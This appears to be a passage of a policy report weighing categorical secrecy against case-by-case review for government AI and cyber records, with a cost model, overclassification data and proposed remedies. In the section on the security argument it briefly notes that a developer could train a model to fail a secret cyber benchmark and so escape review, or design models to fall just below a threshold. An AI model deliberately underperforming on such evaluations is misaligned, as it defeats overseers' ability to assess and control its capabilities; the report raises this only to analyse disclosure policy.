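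Most of these claims also require the agency to foresee harm from disclosure. ONCD (2026) reported in March that it confirms in its letters to requesters that it has considered foreseeable harm. Under Judge Millett's ruling in the FBI case, though, an agency must explain how releasing the particular information would cause harm. No court was known to have ruled on the 30 records by 6 November, and the agencies could still justify their claims more fully in sworn declarations.

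### The 2015 Act and GOLD EAGLE

The agencies' Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats. The Act protects companies from some lawsuits for sharing two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" describes a threat, such as a method of attack or a security flaw, and a "defensive measure" detects or counters one. When a company shares either with the federal government under the Act, agencies must withhold it "without discretion" from the public.

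This is a strict categorical exemption. It depends on the content of the information and how the government got it. Officials can't release information about a shared flaw under FOIA, even if they think it harmless. The exemption has no foreseeable-harm test or public-interest override.

The clause seems a poor fit for the records in the index. The government wrote the framework, so no company shared it with the government. A procedure for storing a model securely might count as a defensive measure, but it would be exempt only if a company had supplied it under the Act. A list of approved customers doesn't describe a threat. Unless the records contain material that Bot Mutiny's description leaves out, Exemption 3 looks like the weakest of the four grounds.

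A categorical exemption fits GOLD EAGLE much better. The White House launched this clearinghouse on 14 July under another part of Executive Order 14409. It collects reports of software vulnerabilities across industries, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates repairs. A report of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker immediately, and a company might not send one if a journalist could request it the next day. Hardly any of these reports would be safe to release when they arrive, so assessing each one at that point would mostly waste effort.

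The danger usually falls after a fix reaches users, but the exemption doesn't expire then. When a vendor fixes a flaw within Project Zero's deadline, Project Zero normally publishes the details 30 days later. Under the 2015 Act, the government's copy of a similar report stays exempt. Companies and researchers may publish their own accounts, but outsiders can't use FOIA to find out whether GOLD EAGLE passed on a warning promptly or held it for months.

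The Act as a whole has an expiry date, which Congress keeps moving. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 for about six weeks, and short extensions then extended it to 30 September 2026. In August 2026 the Senate passed a funding bill that would keep it in force until 11 December 2026, while a House bill contained no extension. Protect Democracy expected the House to accept the Senate's version in early September. A separate House defence bill would extend the Act by ten years, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wanted unrelated changes first.

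If the Act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they shared afterward. A senior official said that without an extension GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged".

Congress therefore has to decide on the protections while the public knows very little about the programme. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the White House hasn't disclosed which companies are participating, their terms or the legal authority for the clearinghouse. The four agencies listed no terms of participation in October. They may not hold any, since the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon also launched the programme and weren't part of the lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which leads the programme, hadn't specifically requested funding for it for 2027. None of this information describes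 a software flaw, so the need to protect vulnerability reports doesn't justify keeping it secret.

### What the security argument covers

The strongest argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that if its tasks were public, a developer could train a model to fail them and escape the review while keeping most of its hacking ability. A developer could also accidentally train on the tasks and spoil the test. Detailed results can be dangerous too, because they might show which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or which attacks its safeguards miss. And if the NSA based any tasks on its own hacking methods, publishing those tasks would reveal the methods.

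These are good reasons to classify the tasks, but they apply unevenly to everything else the government has withheld.

| Withheld item | How well the argument applies | What officials could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and scoring | Very well | The skills it measures, and how officials checked that it works |
| The exact threshold | Fairly well, since a developer could aim just below it | A rough description of the abilities that bring a model under review |
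| Detailed results for a model | Well, at least until the developer fixes the weaknesses | The details that are safe after a fix |
| CAISI's overall findings on US models | Poorly | A summary like the one for GLM-5.2 |
| The framework's text | Poorly, except for any details of how the government secures models | Nearly all of it |
| Trusted partners' names | Partly, because thieves could target them | The number of partners, their industries and the selection criteria |
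| Legal authority | Not at all | A short statement of the laws that officials rely on |

Keeping the threshold from the public does little to stop developers from gaming it if officials tell developers what it is. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers, who have the strongest motive to design models that fall below the threshold. Secrecy would work better if officials told a developer only whether its model was covered, but the company would then find it harder to plan or to challenge a mistake.

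Publishing overall findings could still cause some harm. If CAISI announced that one American model was far better than the others at finding software flaws, criminals might try to get access to it. But developers already advertise cyber scores when they release their models, so criminals would usually learn little new from an official summary. Customers and legislators could use it to learn whether someone other than the developer had confirmed the score.

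## Comparing the errors and accountability costs of the two methods

People who decide which records are too dangerous to release can make two kinds of mistake. They can release a record that helps someone do harm, or withhold a harmless one. Officials who withhold a whole class of records never release a dangerous record from that class, but they also withhold every harmless one in it. Officials who review each record make some mistakes of both kinds, and someone has to pay for the reviews.

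### An illustrative cost model

Some simple arithmetic shows when each method costs less. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers in an arbitrary unit of cost. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the share of records in the class that are hazardous.
- *H* is the harm of releasing a hazardous record.
- *A* is the cost of withholding a harmless record, mostly lost accountability.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing a record.
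- *m* is the share of hazardous records that reviewers wrongly release.
- *f* is the share of harmless records that reviewers wrongly withhold.

Withholding the class causes an average loss of (1 − *p*)*A* per record. The average loss under review is *c* + *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fA*. Suppose that *A* = 10, *H* = 1,000, *c* = 1, *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.3. A dangerous release is then a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, and reviewers miss one dangerous record in twenty.

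| Share hazardous (*p*) | Withhold the class | Review each record | Release everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 500 |
| 0.105 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 4.05 | 1 |

When half the records are hazardous, review costs 27.5 per record, and 25 of that comes from dangerous records that reviewers release by mistake. When only one record in a hundred is hazardous, those mistakes cost just 0.5, and review avoids most of the cost of needless secrecy. The two methods cost the same when

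*p* = [(1 − *f*)*A* − *c*] ÷ [(1 − *f*)*A* + *mH*] = 6 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.105

With these numbers, a categorical exemption costs least if more than about 10.5% of the records are hazardous. Releasing everything unread costs least if fewer than about 0.4% are, and case-by-case review costs least between the two.

If reviewers withhold everything, *m* is 0 and *f* is 1, so review costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*A*, the cost of reading the class plus the cost of withholding it. The White House cyber office may have come close to this when it withheld all 30 records in the Protect Democracy case, though some of its reasons may be valid.

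Governments hope that AI will make review cheaper. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification because there were too many for people to read, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The report is from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's classification system. The Pentagon is starting its own pilot (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

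Lower costs alone would change the comparison little. If *c* fell by 90%, the break-even share would rise only from 10.5% to about 12%, whereas it would rise to 35% if reviewers missed one dangerous record in a hundred instead of one in twenty. A cheap AI reviewer that is no more accurate than a person would therefore be most useful for files that are mostly harmless.

### Where the simple version goes wrong

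Nobody knows *H*, the harm from a bad release. A decision-maker who cares only about expected losses needs only its average, but a very unlikely disaster can account for most of that average. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a bad release does 100 units of harm and a 1% chance that it does 100,000. The average is 1,099, and the unlikely case contributes 91% of it. A decision to keep thousands of records secret could then rest almost entirely on a scenario that nobody has observed. The scenario may be realistic, as it is for some pandemic viruses, but anyone who wants secrecy can also justify it by imagining a worse one. If the average were 10,000, a categorical exemption would have lower expected losses than case-by-case review whenever more than 1.2% of the records were hazardous.

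The harm done by the records reviewers miss also matters more than the average harm of hazardous records. A competent reviewer will probably recognise a complete attack prompt but might overlook a slightly useful hint. If the missed records did only 200 units of harm on average, case-by-case review would be better than a categorical exemption as long as no more than 35% of records were hazardous. But the missed records could also be more harmful than average, because a new kind of danger may look harmless to anyone but a specialist.

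The cost model adds up harms one record at a time, so it misses the danger of two documents that are harmless separately but together describe a working attack. A reviewer who sees only one of them will miss it too. This part of the mosaic argument is sound, but it usually justifies less secrecy than agencies ask for. If two records in a file of ten complete an attack only when read together, withholding one of them is enough. That loses 10 units, while withholding all ten loses 100. The reviewer must know what others have already released, which favours a central office over scattered ones. Records can also be more useful to the public in combination. For example, twenty missed repair deadlines would suggest neglect, even though a single one could be bad luck.

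Categories tend to widen. Suppose a class contains 100 reports, half of them dangerous. Withholding them all costs 500 units and reviewing them costs 2,750, so withholding is the better method. Officials then extend the category to 900 related reports, none of them dangerous. Withholding all 1,000 costs 9,500, nineteen times as much as before, and protects no additional dangerous information. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost 6,350, so review now costs less than withholding, even though the review process has not improved. Withholding only the original 100 and releasing the rest would cost just 500.

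A Pentagon proposal could greatly widen the category of information exempt from disclosure. In July 2026 the department asked Congress for broad authority to withhold "controlled unclassified information", according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). Agencies already use this label for unclassified material that needs careful handling, including private details, business secrets and law-enforcement files. A broad label does limited damage when staff use it only to decide which records to store securely, but it would do much more if officials could also use it to refuse requests for those records.

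**Hazardous records can matter for accountability.** The dam flood maps and the botulinum sequence were dangerous but also had public value, so withholding such records has a downside. Intelligence records about the attacks of 11 September 2001 are another example. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes how the government released some of them on the 25th anniversary, after nearly two decades of pressure from one of its own advisory boards.

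Let *V* be the accountability value of a hazardous record. Including it adds *pV* to the loss from withholding the class and *p*(1 − *m*)*V* to the loss from review. If half the records are hazardous and *V* is 500, the total is 255 for withholding the class and 265 for review. The difference is small compared with the loss the two methods share. Reviewers could recover part of that loss by redacting records, and vetted outsiders could recover some of it by reading them in confidence. Redaction requires someone to read each record, but a legislature could give vetted people access to a whole category at once.

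### How much the US government overclassifies

The US classification system provides the most evidence on how often officials withhold harmless records, although much of it is weak. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that half of classified information was improperly classified. Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reports that William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, put the share at "almost even beyond 50-50" where classification depended on judgement. The subcommittee's chairman said that some estimates reached 90%. As examples, he said that officials had classified a former dictator's taste in cocktails and a facetious plot against Santa Claus.

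The range had hardly narrowed by 2023, when, according to *Senate Hearing 118-57*, senators heard that experts thought the government could safely publish between 50% and 90% of classified material. Other guesses are lower, some around 10%. Haave and Leonard had good reason to know the system and little reason to exaggerate its faults, so their estimates deserve some weight, but those estimates were impressions, not results from a sample. The 2023 range also doesn't measure how much material was wrongly classified, because an official may have been right in 1985 to classify a record that would be safe to publish now.

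Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how careless the reviewers are. With the invented error rates above, they correctly release 70% of harmless records. If 10% of the records they see are hazardous, 74% of what they withhold is still harmless. If only 1% are hazardous, that share rises to 97%. Fairly careful reviewers can therefore withhold mostly harmless records, just because hazardous ones are rare. Finding *f* would also require the number of harmless records that officials considered and left unclassified, which nobody counts.

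The government has stopped counting the records it classifies. For fiscal year 2017, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported 58,501 original decisions, in which an official judges that information needs protection, and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone reuses information already classified. Those are the latest government-wide figures because agencies' data were too poor to continue the count, according to Lauren Harper's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

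Classification is case-by-case in principle, since an official must predict damage. But there were more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so most of the daily work applies categories that someone defined earlier. Agencies write these categories in classification guides. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found some deficiency in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. Someone who follows a guide that gives no reasons can't tell whether the original reason for classifying the information still holds.

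Two sets of inspections measured error rates, but neither covers overclassification in general. ISOO checked 161 classified documents in 2024 and found errors in 34%. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little bearing on whether the document should have been secret. A more relevant audit began after a historian noticed in 2005 that documents he had copied years before, some from the Korean War era, had vanished from the National Archives. The Archives audited more than 25,000 public documents that agencies had reclassified since 1995 and judged 24% of the decisions improper, according to Reason's *Open Secrets* (2006). That is well below the officials' estimates, but agencies had made the effort to pull these documents from open shelves, so their reasons were probably better than usual.

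Incentives help explain the mistakes. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, testified at the 2023 hearing that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much (Goitein (2023)). An official in that position will sensibly withhold anything doubtful, however well the harm test is written. Safety staff at an AI company probably face similar incentives, since a leaked attack method could end a career and an over-redacted report probably wouldn't.

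### When outsiders make the government look again

A person can ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release, appeal within the agency, and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel consists of officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House. A CIA representative joins for CIA material. The panel decides by majority, and only the President can overrule it.

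Of the 3,168 documents the panel ruled on between 1996 and 2019, it released 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the classification of the other 25%, according to ISCAP's *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). In fiscal year 2024 it decided on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and six in part. In both periods it overruled the agencies at least partly on three-quarters or more of the documents. This is striking because the panel's members work for the departments that keep the secrets and are hardly biased towards openness.

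The appeals are not a random sample, however, so they don't show that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the process. They know the archives well and presumably choose appeals they expect to win. Much of what they request is also decades old, such as files on Laos in 1961, so its danger has had time to fade. And a partial release counts as overruling the agency even if the panel releases only a few more lines.

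Some of the selection works the other way, because the panel tends to see records that an agency has already defended twice. From 1996 to 2010, 92% of initial requests produced at least part of the record, and 82% of appeals within agencies against complete refusals produced more, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011). Unredacted is the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that uses these procedures heavily. The panel still released more from 65% of the records it saw in those years. This is good evidence that agencies' own reviewers withhold too much in contested cases, but the figures don't measure the rate in other cases. They also don't count dangerous records that agencies wrongly released, since nobody appeals against those releases.

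The panel's main weakness is that it is slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and about 1,200 were waiting in 2024. That year the panel decided 14, closed 44 for other reasons and received 34 new ones. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. In August 2026 the panel released 38 documents in appeal 2008-026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* (2026), so the requester had apparently waited about 18 years.

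Its rulings also haven't always changed what agencies do next. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but reported no appreciable effect on some agencies' practices. New rules from August 2026 are meant to fix this by requiring agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's decisions and to apply those decisions in their own reviews (ISOO (2026)). The panel will also look for chances to settle many appeals at once by ruling on a type of information. This would turn individual judgements into categories for release, which is a good use of a slow and careful reviewer.

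More than half of the pending declassification appeals exist because an agency missed its own deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The appeals panel may now send these back to the agency, which then gets another year to answer a request it had already failed to answer within a year. Some requesters will therefore wait longer for an overdue decision.

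### Whether protection from disclosure brings in reports

The cost model also leaves out the usual argument for a categorical exemption, that people will report more if they know their reports will stay secret. Suppose 1% of reports are hazardous, so that withholding them all costs 5.43 units more per report than reviewing them. If each report is worth 50 units to the authorities, the categorical exemption is better overall if review deters more than about 12% of reports. That threshold is fairly low, so the comparison depends heavily on whether review actually deters reporting.

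The evidence from cybersecurity is discouraging. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects the information they share from disclosure. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, a 2024 inspector general's report found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%.

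The legal protection did not lapse in those years, so it can't explain the fall. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA attributed part of the drop to a federal partner that stopped sharing because of security concerns. Participation had grown under the same law in 2019 and 2020, by 13% among non-federal members (DHS OIG (2022)). The number of indicators later recovered, from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but most of the increase came from one private participant.

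So secrecy was not enough to keep reports coming. It may still have been necessary, because companies might have shared even less without it, but nobody ran the system without the exemption to compare.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has been much more successful. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report near misses and hazards to it. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, the system has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. It received 92,228 in 2015 (NASA, 2016).

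Its success is often credited to confidentiality, but reporters get much more than that:

1. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying.
2. NASA removes the names of people and companies. NASA says that nobody has ever breached a reporter's identity.
3. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement.
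4. Someone who breaks a rule can sometimes avoid a penalty, and one condition is having sent NASA a written report of the incident.

The last of these gives people a selfish reason to report, which secrecy alone does not. The totals don't show how much each feature contributes. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board also investigate accidents separately, so the promise of confidentiality doesn't hide the worst events.

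NASA also withholds much less than California does under SB 53. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the alerts, studies, newsletters and database of reports that NASA uses to share what it learns. NASA protects reporters' identities as a category but publishes much of the content of their reports.

The arrangement would probably suit employees of AI companies better than the companies themselves. There are so many pilots that an account of a near miss rarely identifies one, but only a few companies train the largest models, so a report could more easily identify the company. SB 53's annual reports have the same problem. Relief from penalties is also riskier when the reporter is a large company whose negligence may have caused the incident. A state could still copy the practice of having one body collect reports and another impose penalties.

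### Matching remedies to errors

Reformers often present their proposals as ways to reduce secrecy in general. But the remedies correct different errors, and some make another error worse.

| Remedy | Error it corrects | Effect in the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Secrecy that outlasts the danger | Stops the cost of withholding once *p* has fallen |
| Narrow definition | Harmless records inside a category | Raises *p* within the class |
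| Written reasons | Careless refusals | Lowers *f* and raises *c* |
| Second review of refusals | Harmless records withheld | Lowers *f* and raises *m* |
| Second review of releases | Dangerous records released | Lowers *m* and raises *f* |
| Access for legislators and vetted researchers | Lost accountability, even where secrecy is justified | Lowers *A* and *V*, with some risk of leaks |
| Aggregate statistics | Secrecy on a scale that nobody notices | Helps outsiders estimate *f* |
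| Ban on hiding error or embarrassment | Deliberate misuse | Releases records with high *A* and little or no *H* |

Expiry dates suit AI well because many hazards fade as developers repair flaws and replace models. If half the records in a class are hazardous at first and that share halves every year, case-by-case review becomes preferable to a categorical exemption after a little over two years, and releasing everything becomes best after about seven. But somebody has to carry out the release. The US government is supposed to declassify most records automatically after 25 years, yet in 2023 senators heard that this doesn't work in practice and that hundreds of millions of pages were waiting. Agencies can also get exemptions at 25, 50 and 75 years. In 2026 the appeals panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram because it concerned human intelligence.

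Embargoes on software flaws work better, largely because the researcher who found the flaw already has the details and can publish them. An expiry date for AI records should work the same way, making release the default. Records of lasting hazards, such as flaws in openly released models, need a review date instead.

Narrow definitions are the easiest remedy, as the example of the 900 extra reports shows, but drafters can't foresee every danger. A legislature could address this by combining a short list of exempt content, such as working attack prompts, with a harm test for everything else. Officials would then rarely need to review the most obviously dangerous records, and could still protect dangerous records that the list missed.

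Written reasons make a careless refusal more work and easier to challenge, though they don't always lead to release, as the HSBC and FBI cases show. They would probably work better if someone also faced consequences for bad ones. Harper proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification. Such penalties would partly balance the incentives Goitein described. For dangerous information they should be mild, because a reviewer who feared wrongful release and wrongful refusal equally would release too much when wrongful release is a hundred times worse.

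A second review can lower or raise the cost, depending on which decisions it covers and how common hazardous records are. Suppose a second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. If 1% of records are hazardous, checking every refusal and releasing whatever the second reviewer thinks is safe cuts the cost per record from 4.47 to 3.17. In a class where half the records are hazardous, the same check raises the cost from 27.5 to about 51, because the second reviewer mistakenly releases some hazardous records that the first had withheld. Checking the releases instead lowers the cost in that class to about 5.2, almost as low as withholding everything, while still releasing about half of the harmless records.

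Appeals are therefore most useful for files that are mostly harmless, while requiring a second signature before release works best for mostly dangerous ones. A second review helps less if both reviewers learned from the same guide, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The second reviewer also has to decide quickly enough to be useful, which a panel with ISCAP's backlog would not do.

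Giving legislators and vetted researchers access to a record helps even when everyone agrees that the public shouldn't see it. Such access let outsiders correct the impression left by the novice virology trial and by Anthropic's risk report. But the risk of a leak grows with each reader. If 20 people see a hazardous record and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the expected harm is about 20 units. The benefit outweighs that harm if the record's accountability value is 500 units and these readers can recover at least a tenth of it, or 50 units.

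How well this remedy works depends on what vetted readers are allowed to do with what they read. A legislator who can't mention what she has read can ask better questions in private, but she can't easily explain her vote. Vetted readers should at least be free to publish their overall conclusion.

Agencies can publish aggregate statistics even about very secret activities. US intelligence agencies publish yearly figures on surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications with help from American companies. According to ExecutiveGov, the 2026 report gives the number of court orders (three) and tracks searches for information about Americans. The underlying records stay classified. Readers can't tell from the totals whether any particular search was proper, but they can notice a sudden increase and ask about it.

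For AI records, the most useful figures would be the number of records reviewed, the number withheld in full and in part, the grounds claimed, and the results of appeals. A random audit would be even more informative, because it would avoid the selection that makes ISCAP's track record hard to interpret. If an independent reviewer read 200 randomly chosen withheld records and found 60 of them harmless, the true share of harmless records among those withheld would probably be between about 24% and 36%. Auditing released records could help roughly estimate how many dangerous ones got out, but the sample would have to be large because such records are rare. Agencies and companies could do this for a tiny fraction of the cost of reviewing everything twice.

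The President's rules on classification already ban using it to hide error or embarrassment. The ban is weak because it depends on motive. An official who wants to hide a blunder can usually find a real security concern in the same file, and it is hard to prove which reason mattered. Staff may also not know the rule. ISOO found in 2024 that one agency's training for people who reuse classified information lacked some of the required material on these prohibitions.

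A ban would be easier to enforce if it depended on what the record contains. Whenever a record describes a mistake by the organisation that wants to withhold it, someone outside that organisation could decide which parts are dangerous. This rule would cover a log of warnings that a developer's staff had missed, even if the developer was sincerely worried about attackers. The outside reviewer could black out the technical details and publish the dates of the warnings and what the staff did about each one.
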